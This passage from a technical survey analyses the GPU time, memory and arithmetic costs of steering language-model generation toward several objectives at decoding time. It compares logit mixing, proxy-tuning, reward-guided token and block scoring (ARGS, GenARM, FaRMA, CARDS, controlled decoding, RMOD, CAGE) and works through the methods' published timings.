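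The specialised models can also be much smaller than the model that they steer. Shi and colleagues describe this as a multi-objective version of proxy-tuning, an earlier method with a single objective. If $\pi_L$ is a large untuned model, $\pi_S$ a small untuned one and $\pi_{S,i}$ the small model after training for objective $i$, the next token is

$$y_t=\arg\max_s\;\frac{\pi_L(s\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_S(s\mid x,y_{<t})}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\pi_{S,i}(s\mid x,y_{<t})^{\,w_i}.$$

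Dividing by the small untuned model leaves only the change that training made, which the formula then applies to the large model. Each token takes one pass through the large model and $k+1$ passes through small ones. The table gives the number of parameters that the GPUs must read per token, assuming three objectives and specialised models of 7 billion parameters. The large model in the last row has 70 billion.

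| Version of logit mixing | Models run for each token | Parameters read |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, forward KL or α-divergence | $k$ specialised models | 42 GB |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, exact rule | $k$ specialised models and the reference | 56 GB |
| Reverse KL, weights that do not sum to one | $k$ specialised models and the reference | 56 GB |
| Small models steering a large one | 1 large model, $k$ small tuned models and 1 small untuned model | 196 GB |

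The total size of the models matters more than their number. Steering in the last row uses five models but adds only 40% to the 140 GB the large model needs alone. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues mixed two models of 13 billion parameters, one trained for safety and one for general quality, with a coding model of 7 billion. Reading all three takes 66 GB per token, 2.5 times as much as reading one of the larger models.

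Every model also has to process the prompt. On a B200, a 7-billion-parameter model needs at least 5.8 milliseconds of arithmetic for a prompt of 928 tokens, the median in the Azure conversation trace. Three such models need 17 milliseconds before the first token can appear, unless they run on separate GPUs.

All the models must share a tokenizer, because the software adds up their scores entry by entry. If entry 5,000 stands for "deer" in one vocabulary and for a comma in another, the sum is meaningless. This requirement limits which small models can serve as guides. A LLaMA 2 model, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, cannot directly steer a Llama 3 model, whose vocabulary has about 128,000.

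Mixing takes no more compute than merging if the specialised models differ only in the final linear layer, which turns the last hidden vector into logits. Averaging that layer's parameters then gives exactly the mixed logits, so one pass is enough. When the models differ in earlier layers, merging and mixing can give very different results. Shi and colleagues took two T5-Large models and reversed the sign of the query and key matrices in the last two layers of one of them. The signs cancel inside the attention layer, so the altered model behaves exactly as before and MOD gives the same result, but the merged model became noticeably worse.

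### Three ways to run the models

The previous section gave the minimum time per step for one policy of $N$ parameters, with $B$ conversations in the batch and a KV cache of $C$ bytes per conversation. An operator can run $k$ such models one after another on one GPU, each on its own GPU, or as branches of one batch if they are adapters on a shared base model.

Running them in turn repeats the whole step $k$ times:

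$$t\;\ge\;k\left(\frac{BC}{\mathrm{BW}}+\max\left\{\frac{Ns}{\mathrm{BW}},\frac{2NB}{F}\right\}\right).$$

Latency is therefore $k$ times that of one policy, and throughput falls to $1/k$. Starting all the models at once on one GPU doesn't help much on a well-tuned server, because they compete for the same memory bandwidth. It can help in research code, where the GPU is often idle until the software starts the next operation. *MATO* reports a ratio of about 2.4 for MOD with two models, which is consistent with running the models one after another with some added overhead.

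With a separate GPU for each model, each decoding step takes as long as the slowest model, plus the time to exchange logits. For 32 conversations and a vocabulary of 32,000, each model sends about 2 MB of logits per step. A PCIe 5.0 link carries that in 0.03 milliseconds, under 1% of a 3.8-millisecond step, although the GPUs also have to wait for each other at every token. Users notice almost no slowdown, but the operator pays for $k$ GPUs. With a merged policy, three GPUs could serve 96 conversations at that speed instead of 32.

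Operators who already have three GPUs should normally put one model on each. If each GPU instead holds all three models and serves ten or eleven of the 32 conversations, a step still takes at least 7.3 milliseconds, because every GPU has to read all three sets of parameters.

Adapters allow a cheaper arrangement. The server copies each conversation $k$ times within the batch and applies a different adapter to each copy. The GPU reads the base model once for all the copies:

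$$t\;\ge\;\frac{kBC}{\mathrm{BW}}+\max\left\{\frac{Ns}{\mathrm{BW}},\frac{2NkB}{F}\right\}.$$

The models share only the reads of the base parameters. The arithmetic grows with $k$, and so does the cache, since each adapter produces its own keys and values. The table below applies the three formulas to three models with the dimensions of LLaMA 2 7B on B200s, with 1,000 tokens in each conversation. It leaves out the small overhead of the adapters and of communication between GPUs.

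| Conversations | Merged policy, one GPU | Three models in turn, one GPU | Three models, three GPUs | Three adapter branches, one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 ms | 5.4 ms | 1.8 ms | 1.9 ms |
| 8 | 2.3 ms | 6.8 ms | 2.3 ms | 3.3 ms |
| 32 | 3.8 ms | 11.5 ms | 3.8 ms | 8.0 ms |
| 80 | 7.0 ms | 21.0 ms | 7.0 ms | 17.5 ms |

For a single conversation, the two extra branches add only 7% to the time per token, because the GPU's arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. With 80 conversations, the branches take 2.5 times as long as the merged policy. Most of this increase comes from reading the caches. In a model with much smaller caches, or with very short texts, the branches would add almost no time up to about 94 conversations, when the batch contains 281 sequences and arithmetic becomes the limit. Beyond that, the time per token would rise relative to the merged policy's until it was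 three times as long at 281 conversations.

On a busy server, other users' requests use most of the capacity that a single request would leave idle. An experiment that runs one request at a time can therefore show almost no slowdown from adapter branches that would more than halve the same GPU's throughput on a busy server.

Sharing the base parameters does not speed up prompt processing, because that step is already limited by arithmetic. For an Azure-style conversation with a 928-token prompt and a 41-token response, three branches together take at least 97 milliseconds, compared with 80 for a merged policy. About two thirds of the difference comes from processing the prompt three times.

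Shi and colleagues discuss memory more than speed. They acknowledge that MOD needs more memory than methods with a single policy because it has to load several models at once. Three models of 7 billion parameters would fill 42 of the 48 GB on an RTX A6000, the GPU used for their main experiments. The 66 GB combination with the coding model would not fit on a single A6000.

They suggest using low-rank adapters or distributing the models over several devices. Three rank-8 adapters and their shared base model take up about 14.2 GB, compared with 42 GB for three full models. However, the adapters save time only if the software runs them as branches of one batch. If it activates them one after another, the GPU reads the base model three times per token, which is about as much data as reading three full models. Distributing the models does not reduce the total memory, but no single GPU has to hold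 all of them, and latency stays low.

### Branches that differ only in the prompt

*MATO* times the same method with sequential and parallel branches, which makes it possible to test these predictions. The method runs one model several times with different instructions, such as a request for concise language or for explanations that suit a beginner, so it needs no specialised models.

For each token, the method runs the model $k+2$ times: once for each of the $k$ objectives with only that objective's description in the prompt, once with no description, and once with all the descriptions and the user's weights.

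The pass without a description provides a baseline for measuring how well the response serves each objective. If a description raises the probability of the chosen token from 0.10 to 0.20, that objective's score rises by $\beta\log 2$. The method adds up these scores over the response so far and gives more weight to objectives that have fallen behind:

$$w_i^{*}=\frac{w_i\,e^{-\hat R_i/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\hat R_j/\tau}}.$$

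Here $\hat R_i$ is the accumulated score and $w_i$ the user's original weight. With equal original weights, accumulated scores of 2 and 1, and $\tau=1$, the new weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The method then mixes the branches as MOD does under reverse KL and multiplies the result by the probabilities from the prompt that contains all the objectives:

$$\pi'(s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{all}}(s)\prod_{i=1}^{k}\pi_{\text{obj},i}(s)^{\,w_i^{*}}.$$

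The changing weights affect only this formula, not the text of any prompt, so each branch can keep its KV cache from one token to the next.

The measurements, on A100 GPUs, are in seconds per token. The last column is for a single ordinary prompt that lists all the objectives.

| Objectives | Branches | Sequential | Parallel | One prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
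| 6 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The sequential times rise by 0.40 seconds over eight additional objectives. This is 0.05 seconds per objective, the time one pass of an ordinary policy takes in the same paper, and it matches the formula for running models in turn. The totals are slightly lower than expected, since four passes of 0.05 seconds would take 0.20 seconds and twelve would take 0.60. Perhaps the implementation combines two of the passes, or some of the fixed overhead occurs only once per token.

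The parallel times are also consistent with what we would expect. An A100 reaches its arithmetic limit at roughly 150 to 200 sequences, so a batch of twelve should take only slightly longer than a batch of four. The measured time increases by 0.03 seconds, or 25%, for three times as many branches. With ten objectives, running the branches in parallel makes the method 3.7 times as fast.

These timings do not cover the case where arithmetic limits speed. With ten objectives, each request takes up twelve places in the batch. On a B200, 23 requests would reach the limit of about 281 sequences, beyond which each request would take up to twelve times as much computation as one with a single prompt. *MATO*'s parallel latencies are therefore good evidence of how long one user would wait, but not of what a busy service would cost to run.

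Processing the prompt can also take a lot of compute. In *MATO*'s template, the description of the objective comes before the user's query, so every branch computes different keys and values for the query. Ten objectives require twelve branches, so with a 928-token query the model must process more than 11,000 tokens before it begins its response. If the descriptions came after the query, the branches could share one cached copy of the query's keys and values, which separately trained models could not do. This change might affect how well the model follows the descriptions, so it would need testing.

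The number of branches can grow faster than in this method. *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (2025) uses an expert prompt and an adversarial prompt for each objective, and steers by the contrast between them. This requires at least $2k$ branches for $k$ objectives, or at least 20 for ten objectives.

### The eighty optimisation steps

Even when run in parallel, *MATO*'s method takes at least twice as long per token as a single prompt. Part of the extra time goes into the 80 optimisation steps it performs on the mixed probabilities before picking each token. The update rule comes from *Amulet*, which treats the choice of each token as a separate online learning problem.

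Each step compares the current probabilities with $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the probabilities from the prompt without any description, and raises the probability of tokens that the descriptions have already made more likely. Two penalties keep the result close to the mixture $\pi'$ and to the previous step's result. The 80 steps only update lists with one number per token in the vocabulary, without running the language model.

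The steps therefore require little arithmetic. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and ten operations per entry, 80 steps need roughly 0.12 billion operations, compared with 16 billion for one forward pass of an 8-billion-parameter model. Launching hundreds of small GPU kernels probably takes longer than the arithmetic, and *MATO* reports that latency grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

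The published times don't show exactly how much of each token's time the steps take. With two objectives, the parallel version takes 0.06 seconds longer than a single prompt, but that difference also includes the rest of the method's software. If the steps took all 0.06 seconds, only 0.10 seconds would remain for the four passes in the sequential version, half of the 0.20 seconds they should need at 0.05 seconds each. The steps therefore probably take well under 0.06 seconds.

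Most of this cost is avoidable, because the published update rule has a simple solution. Each step only combines the logarithms of $\pi'$ and $\pi_{\text{base}}$, so the result after $T$ steps is always

$$\pi_T(s)\;\propto\;\pi'(s)\left(\frac{\pi'(s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(s)}\right)^{g_T}.$$

The exponent depends on the settings and the number of steps, but not on the prompt or the token. It starts at $g_0=g_1=0$ and follows

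$$g_t=\frac{\eta\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{t-1}(1+g_j)+g_{t-1}}{(t-1)\lambda\eta+1},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push away from $\pi_{\text{base}}$, $\lambda$ the strength of the pull towards $\pi'$, and $\eta$ the size of each step. With *MATO*'s settings of 0.5, 1 and 10, the exponent is 0.87 after 20 steps and 0.93 after 80, and it approaches 1 if the steps continue. The software can calculate this number once, before the service starts, and replace the 80 updates for each token with a single weighted sum.

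The optimisation improves the responses. When the researchers removed it from a test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the average preference score given by GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 2.99 to 2.83. The single weighted sum would keep this gain, since it produces the same probabilities apart from rounding, but it would still require the $k+2$ forward passes.

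## Guiding generation with reward models

The extra computation in reward-guided decoding depends on what the reward models score and how often they run. They can score candidate tokens one at a time, the whole vocabulary at once, blocks of text, or complete responses. In one comparison on a single GPU, the slowest of four guided methods took 18 times as long as the fastest.

### Scoring each candidate token

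Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, apply an ordinary reward model at every step of generation. The base model computes its scores for the next token, and the software keeps the $n$ most likely tokens as candidates. It appends each candidate $v$ to the text so far, $x$, runs the reward model on the result and computes

$$s(v)=\mathrm{LM}(v\mid x)+\gamma\,r([x,v]),$$

where $\mathrm{LM}$ is the base model's score and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the base model gives "Sure" a score of −0.5 and "Check" −1.5, while the reward model gives them 0.2 and 1.2. With $\gamma=1.5$ the totals are −0.2 and 0.3, so the software picks "Check".

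Scoring $n$ candidates at each token with a separate reward model for each of $k$ objectives takes $n\times k$ evaluations per token. With ten candidates and three objectives, that is 30 evaluations per token, or 9,000 for a 300-token response.

Khanov and colleagues used a reward model to guide a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with ten candidates per token. The average reward was 19.56% higher than with unguided greedy decoding. They measured this gain with the same reward model, so part of it may come from exploiting that model's flaws. Using 40 candidates instead of ten changed the results only slightly, so there is little reason to run four times as many evaluations.

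*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) uses a reward model in which each token attends only to earlier text, so the model can use a KV cache and process only the candidate token itself. Once the software has chosen a token, it keeps that candidate's keys and values and discards those of the others. With 20 candidates per step, the reward model processes 6,000 tokens for a 300-token response, not counting the prompt. Rereading the whole text for every candidate would raise that to about 900,000.

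Deng and Raffel used GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to score 20 candidates per token. They estimate that this takes 3.4 times the arithmetic of unguided generation when the base model is GPT-2 Large, but only 1.03 times when it is LLaMA 65B. These figures count operations, so they do not directly predict waiting time. For a single request, the GPU can read the reward model's parameters once for all 20 candidates. The layers of GPT-2 Small hold only about 12% as many parameters as those of GPT-2 Large, so the minimum slowdown is nearer 12% than the 240% implied by the operation count. The higher figure is more relevant to a busy server, where arithmetic can limit speed.

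The 3% estimate for LLaMA 65B also depends on using a GPT-2 reward model, which splits text into different tokens than LLaMA does. Deng and Raffel suspect that this mismatch distorts the rewards. At the same guidance strength, their toxicity measure fell from 0.384 to 0.148 for GPT-2 Large, but only from 0.337 to 0.232 for LLaMA 65B. They suggest using a small model from the base model's family instead. Scoring the 20 candidates with LLaMA 7B would triple the computation needed to run LLaMA 65B unguided. A 1.1-billion-parameter scorer with the same tokenizer would add about a third.

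The software can score the candidates in separate calls or together as one batch. In a batch, they share one read of the scorer's parameters and, with suitable software, one copy of the earlier keys and values. For a scorer with $N_s$ parameters and a cache of $C_s$ bytes per conversation, the scoring step then takes at least

$$t_s\;\ge\;\frac{BC_s}{\mathrm{BW}}+\max\left\{\frac{N_s s}{\mathrm{BW}},\;\frac{2N_s nB}{F}\right\}.$$

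The factor $n$ appears only in the arithmetic. The next table applies this to a base model and a scorer that both have the dimensions of LLaMA 2 7B, on one B200 with 1,000 tokens in each conversation. The last column is for a scorer that rates the whole vocabulary in one pass. The times are minimums per token and include the base model's step.

| Conversations | Unguided | Ten candidates, separate calls | Ten candidates, one batch | Whole vocabulary in one pass |
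|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 ms | 20.0 ms | 3.6 ms | 3.6 ms |
| 8 | 2.3 ms | 25.0 ms | 4.5 ms | 4.5 ms |
| 32 | 3.8 ms | 42.3 ms | 7.9 ms | 7.7 ms |
| 80 | 7.0 ms | 76.9 ms | 17.2 ms | 14.0 ms |

When the server handles one conversation, scoring ten candidates in a batch takes no longer than scoring one. The extra candidates do add time as the number of conversations grows, because the scorer reaches its arithmetic limit at 28 conversations instead of 281. Copying the cache for every candidate, as Deng and Raffel did, also reduces throughput because it uses more memory.

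### Judging an unfinished response

Token-by-token scoring can also be inaccurate, because the usual training loss for a reward model compares the scores of two complete responses and does not constrain the scores of fragments. For example, "I could tell you how to do that, but" may begin a refusal, yet a reward model trained only on complete responses may treat it as a truncated and evasive answer. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which ARGS often produced gibberish as its responses grew longer.

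One remedy, used by a method called PARGS, is to train the reward model on partial responses as well, assuming that the beginning of a preferred response is better than the beginning of a rejected one. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu et al., 2025) shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose the best response in the data and two bad ones all start with opening A, while a mediocre response starts with opening B. The best response beats the mediocre one, which beats both bad ones. Opening A therefore wins only one of its three comparisons with B, and the reward model learns to prefer B even though the best response starts with A.

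Controlled decoding instead trains a value function, which takes an unfinished response and predicts the reward it will receive once the base model completes it. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* describes two ways to train this function. In the simpler one, the base model generates complete responses, and the value function learns to predict each response's final reward from its fragments. The other, called CD-Q, trains the value of each fragment to match the average value after one more token, weighted by the base model's probabilities for that token. Learning to predict rewards early reduces accuracy even on complete responses. Given pairs of complete responses, both versions picked the one that people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for an ordinary reward model.

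Rashid and colleagues object that such a value depends on the model that needs improving. In their example, the base model is equally likely to turn opening A into a response worth 6 or one worth −6, so A's average value is 0. Opening B always leads to a response worth 4, so controlled decoding prefers B. They propose valuing each opening by its best possible completion, which makes A worth 6.

Which rule is better depends on how far the policy may move from the base model. The exact solution for complete responses, described in the background section, implies that the value of a fragment is

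$$V_\beta(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\,\middle|\,y_{\le t}\right].$$

This approaches the average for large $\beta$ and the maximum for small $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, opening A has a value of 5.3, which is higher than B's. With $\beta=10$, its value is only 1.7, which is lower than B's. The average is therefore a good approximation for gentle guidance, while the maximum suits strong guidance, provided the base model can reach the best completion.

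A value function also doesn't have to run once per candidate. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* specifies a scorer that runs once per token and returns values for all possible next tokens. Rashid and colleagues count ten calls per token for the same method because they treat its scorer as returning a single number for each extended text. Their timings for controlled decoding apply to that version.

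### Scoring the whole vocabulary in one pass

GenARM builds the single pass into the definition of the reward. Xu and colleagues write the reward of a response as the sum of its log-probabilities under a learned distribution $\pi_r$:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Any language model can represent $\pi_r$, so one forward pass is enough. Training still uses pairs of complete responses. The model learns token rewards whose sum is higher for the preferred response, so no one has to label individual tokens.

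Xu and colleagues prove that requiring rewards to be log-probabilities does not rule out any objectives. Any reward $r(x,y)$ becomes a log-probability after subtracting $\log\sum_z e^{r(x,z)}$, where $z$ runs over all responses. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so it does not change the differences in reward between responses or the optimal policy.

For several objectives with weights $\alpha_i$, the probability of the next token is

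$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\prod_{i=1}^{k}\pi_r^{(i)}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\,\alpha_i/\beta}.$$

This formula is almost the same as the one for logit mixing, and its guarantee also covers only complete responses. Decoding takes similar resources, except that the base model always runs. With three scorers of 7 billion parameters and a base model of the same size, the GPU reads 56 GB per token, compared with 42 GB for mixing three specialised models. If the base model has 65 billion parameters, the same three scorers add about a third to the 130 GB read for the base model alone.

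FaRMA, the method of Rashid and colleagues, also returns a score for every token in the vocabulary, but it learns these scores differently. Training alternates between two losses. The first is the usual comparison of complete responses. The second makes the value of each fragment equal the highest value among its one-token extensions:

$$V(y_{\le t}\mid x)=\max_{y_{t+1}} V(y_{\le t+1}\mid x).$$

Applying this rule repeatedly over a whole response gives each fragment the reward of its best completion. The scorer's design also makes this training practical, because FaRMA can find the maximum in one pass, while an ordinary reward model would need a separate pass for every token in the vocabulary.

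Rashid and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. The base model was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, and the scorer started from the same model. The results include CARDS, which generates short segments and keeps those whose reward passes a threshold. DPO and PPO train the policy itself, so they need no scorer during generation. The table gives the average number of calls per summary and the total time for 100 summaries. A separate reward model supplied the rewards.

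| Method | Base-model calls | Scorer calls | Total calls | Time | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | one per token | 0 | one per token | 2 min | 0.98 |
| DPO | one per token | 0 | one per token | 2 min | 2.08 |
| PPO | one per token | 0 | one per token | 2 min | 2.05 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 107 | 5 min | 2.05 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 338 | 17 min | 1.73 |
| Controlled decoding | 60 | 603 | 663 | 29 min | 1.15 |
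| PARGS | 58 | 584 | 642 | 31 min | 1.56 |
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 657 | 32 min | 1.46 |

FaRMA is about six times as fast as ARGS and takes 2.5 times as long as an unguided policy. Its reward is close to that of the two trained policies. Given standard errors between 0.14 and 0.19, its reward is clearly higher than that of controlled decoding, but its lead over CARDS is uncertain.

The guided methods differ in speed mostly because they make different numbers of model calls. Each takes between 26 and 30 milliseconds per call, whether the call goes to the base model or to the scorer. Rashid and colleagues do not state whether they timed the methods on the server's A40 or A100 GPUs, but even an A40 can read the weights of a model this size in under 4 milliseconds. Most of the time per call was therefore probably fixed software overhead, which ARGS incurred ten times per token for its scorer alone.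 Scoring the ten candidates in one batch would have reduced ARGS to two calls per token and perhaps six minutes in total.

Xu and colleagues provide evidence for this explanation. They timed the generation of 128 tokens on an RTX A6000, using a base model and a reward model with 7 billion parameters each. GenARM took 7.28 seconds and ARGS took 7.74, a difference of 6%, which is about as expected for a single request with batched candidates. The sixfold gap in the FaRMA experiment thus comes mainly from making separate calls, and a one-pass scorer will probably not shorten one user's wait much if ARGS is already batched. It still has a large advantage on a busy server with short texts, because ten candidate passes and a base pass take 5.5 times as much arithmetic as one scorer pass and a base pass when both models are the same size.

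Rashid and colleagues found similar ratios of generation time in their other experiments, which used larger models. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, 50 dialogue prompts took 2 minutes unguided, 5 with FaRMA and 26 with ARGS. FaRMA's responses were also longer, averaging 90 tokens against 72 for ARGS, so it was 6.5 times as fast per token. A scorer half the size of the base model cut FaRMA's time to 3 minutes but lowered its reward from 1.80 to 1.41, the same as ARGS. With the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, another 50 prompts took 5 minutes unguided, 11 with FaRMA and 48 with ARGS.

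### Scoring blocks and complete responses

Blockwise decoding applies the scorer to longer stretches of text. The base model generates $n$ continuations of $M$ tokens each, the scorer rates them, and the software keeps the highest-rated one and starts the next block from there. If a block is as long as the whole response, this becomes best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ complete responses and returns the one with the highest reward.

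The continuations share the pass that predicts their first token and then separate. For each token that the software keeps, the base model therefore processes

$$\frac{1+n(M-1)}{M}=n-\frac{n-1}{M}$$

tokens, and the scorer runs $n/M$ times. The following table is for 16 candidates.

| Block length | Base-model tokens per token kept | Scorer calls per token kept | Tokens the scorer reads per token kept |
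|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 4 | 16 |
| 16 | 15.1 | 1 | 16 |
| 256 | 15.9 | 0.06 | 16 |

Longer blocks reduce the number of scorer calls, but the scorer still reads every candidate, so its arithmetic stays the same. The saving comes from processing a block's tokens in parallel, which requires fewer sequential calls and fewer reads of the scorer's parameters. Longer blocks also make the base model generate text that is later discarded. With blocks of 16 tokens, this is 15 of every 16 generated tokens. If the two models are the same size, going from single tokens to blocks of 16 raises the total arithmetic per token from 17 passes to about 31.

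Scoring blocks of tokens can be worthwhile because longer text is easier to judge. In the dialogue experiments of *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, scoring single tokens barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness over the trained baselines, while scoring blocks improved them substantially. Longer blocks, up to the maximum of 32 tokens tested, generally gave a higher win rate for the same distance from the base model.

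Blocks also need fewer candidates than best-of-$n$, since the software makes a new selection at every block. For a response of $L$ tokens, an upper bound on the KL divergence from the base model is

$$\left\lceil\frac{L}{M}\right\rceil\left(\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}\right).$$

Best-of-50 has a KL divergence bound of 2.93. Choosing among six candidates per block adds 0.96 per block, so it reaches about the same bound after three blocks. This agrees well with an experiment in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that rewarded long responses. Six candidates per block gave almost the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50, with about an eighth of the generated text.

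Response length is an unusually easy reward to predict, however, because the text so far already reveals part of it. On helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise decoding did not match best-of-$n$. It was more efficient on a base model already trained with DPO, where eight candidates achieved roughly the same result as 32 on the base model without DPO.

Shorter blocks also let the user see text sooner. At 50 tokens per second, best-of-$n$ takes six seconds to generate 300-token responses and must then score them before showing any text. With blocks of 16 tokens, the first text can appear after about a third of a second.

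CARDS generates candidates for each segment until one has a reward that passes a threshold, so the number of candidates varies. If a proportion $p$ of candidates pass, each segment takes $1/p$ attempts on average. In the TL;DR experiment, CARDS made 305 base-model calls per summary. Assuming its summaries were about as long as those of the other methods, it discarded more than 80% of what it generated, which corresponds to five or six attempts per segment.

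The threshold gives operators direct control over the trade-off between time and reward, but a strict threshold is expensive. Rashid and colleagues varied it on both tasks:

| Threshold | Summaries: reward | Summaries: time | Dialogue: reward | Dialogue: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the reward of the DPO policy | 1.73 | 17 min | 1.92 | 20 min |
| 4.25 | 2.16 | 45 min | 2.81 | 50 min |
| 8.5 | 2.60 | 78 min | 2.41 | 110 min |

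On the dialogue task, generation took more than twice as long at the highest threshold as at the middle one, and the average reward was lower, although standard errors of about 0.2 make the decline somewhat uncertain.

Published comparisons disagree on whether CARDS is faster than ARGS. CARDS took about half as long as ARGS in the TL;DR experiment, but on the A6000 Xu and colleagues measured 87 seconds for CARDS and under 8 for ARGS. ARGS's separate scorer calls in the TL;DR experiment explain part of the reversal. Batching those calls might have cut its time to six minutes, which would have made CARDS almost three times slower than ARGS. A different threshold could explain much of the rest.

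A decoder can use rollouts to choose each token by scoring longer texts. The base model writes a continuation for each candidate token, and an ordinary reward model rates the result. This avoids scoring a fragment, but the decoder discards every continuation, including the chosen token's, and generates new ones at the next step. Completing ten candidates at every step of a 128-token response would require generating about 81,000 tokens.

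Xu and colleagues shortened each Transfer-Q continuation to 20 tokens, but the method still took 131 seconds to generate 128 tokens, 18 times as long as GenARM. Running the ten continuations as a batch does not avoid the delay, because the 20 tokens in each must be generated one after another before Transfer-Q can choose a single token of the response.

### Methods designed for several objectives

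When decoding chooses between candidate blocks of text, adding objectives increases only the scoring work, since all scorers can rate the same candidates. With 16 candidates, three separate scorers process 48 tokens for each token kept, but the base model generates no more text than it would with one scorer. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* combines two scorers in this way. Guiding responses to be helpful and harmless also made them longer. Adding a second scorer with a negative weight on length kept the length steady but somewhat lowered the win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness.

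Robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD) replaces the user's weights with worst-case weights. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, aim to raise the objective that a response serves least well. For each block, they look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w}\;\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_iV_i(\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

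where $V_i(\pi)$ is the expected value for objective $i$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the guidance. The best policy for given weights has a closed form, which leaves a convex problem with just one unknown per objective:

$$w^{*}=\arg\min_{w}\;\log\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\left[\exp\left(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_iV_i(z)\right)\right].$$

The software estimates the expectation from the $n$ blocks it has already sampled, improves the weights over several iterations and picks the block with the highest weighted value.

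Suppose one block has values of 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and another has 1.5 and 1.2. With equal weights, the first block scores higher, 1.5 to 1.35. Both blocks score lowest when all the weight is on harmlessness, so RMOD uses that weighting and picks the second.

The iterations do not rerun the base model or the scorer. The scorer is a single network based on GPT-2 Large with one output per objective, so extra objectives barely increase its running time. Son and colleagues therefore claim minimal overhead compared with ordinary controlled decoding. They tested this on an A100 with Gemma 2 2B as the base model and blocks of 16 tokens.

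| Method | Candidates | Seconds per 100 tokens | Relative to one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary policy | 1 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| Best-of-$n$ | 16 | 1.00 | 3.1 |
| Controlled decoding | 16 | 3.14 | 9.8 |
| RMOD | 16 | 3.28 | 10.3 |

The claim holds for the chosen comparison, where finding the weights adds 4.5%, or about 22 milliseconds per block. However, RMOD takes ten times as long as an ordinary policy, and nearly all of the extra time comes from the blockwise decoding it builds on.

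Best-of-16 generates about as many tokens as the blockwise methods in less than a third of the time. The blockwise methods' extra two seconds must come mainly from scoring and from stopping after every block. The delay is about a third of a second per block, which is a lot for a scorer smaller than the base model. Rereading the earlier text at each block, instead of reusing the caches, would explain part of the delay. If that is happening, better software could remove some of the overhead.

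The ordinary policy's time works out to 3.2 milliseconds per token, slightly less than an A100 needs to read Gemma 2 2B's weights once in 16-bit precision. Son and colleagues therefore probably processed several prompts together, and the ratios may differ for a single user.

Using the same number of candidates throughout is somewhat unfair to RMOD, because it achieves a higher worst-case reward with only four candidates than best-of-16 does. Training an ordinary policy on RMOD's responses makes generation even faster. This policy takes 0.32 seconds per 100 tokens, and it beat the base model 57.9% of the time when GPT-4o judged the worst-served objective, compared with 59.1% for RMOD. The policy's balance of objectives is fixed, but users do not set RMOD's weights either.

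CAGE does let the user set weights, but treats the objectives as players in a game. In the version by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, each objective has an autoregressive reward model. The software keeps the 50 most likely tokens, and each player $j$ offers an incentive $y_j(v)$ for every candidate $v$, between zero and its weighted reward $w_jq_j(v)$. The incentives change the base model's probabilities to

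$$\pi(v)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(v)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j y_j(v)\right),$$

where $\tau$ limits how far they can move. Player $j$ maximises $\sum_v\pi(v)\,[w_jq_j(v)-y_j(v)]$, the value it receives minus the incentive it pays. If another player already supports a token, it can offer less.

For every token, the algorithm solves each player's problem while holding the other incentives fixed, and repeats this until the changes are smaller than 0.0001. The base model and the reward models run only once per token, as in GenARM, so finding the equilibrium takes no further forward passes.

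The search for the equilibrium may still take longer than the forward passes. With two objectives and ten rounds, each token requires solving 20 optimisation problems with 50 unknowns each, so a response of 512 tokens requires solving about 10,000. If a general-purpose solver took 5 milliseconds per problem, the response would take an extra 51 seconds. The main text gives no running times and compares CAGE with other methods only on quality.

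Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium also maximises a single function of the token probabilities: the weighted reward, minus a KL penalty, minus a penalty for making any token much less likely than in the base model. This function is concave, so one optimisation over 50 probabilities could in principle replace the repeated rounds and avoid much of their computation.

Swiss-Knife chooses between longer pieces of text. A proposal model generates seven candidates for the next step of the response, and Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, score them with three adapters on a shared base model, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each adapter's score for a candidate of $M$ tokens is

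$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\log\frac{\pi_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

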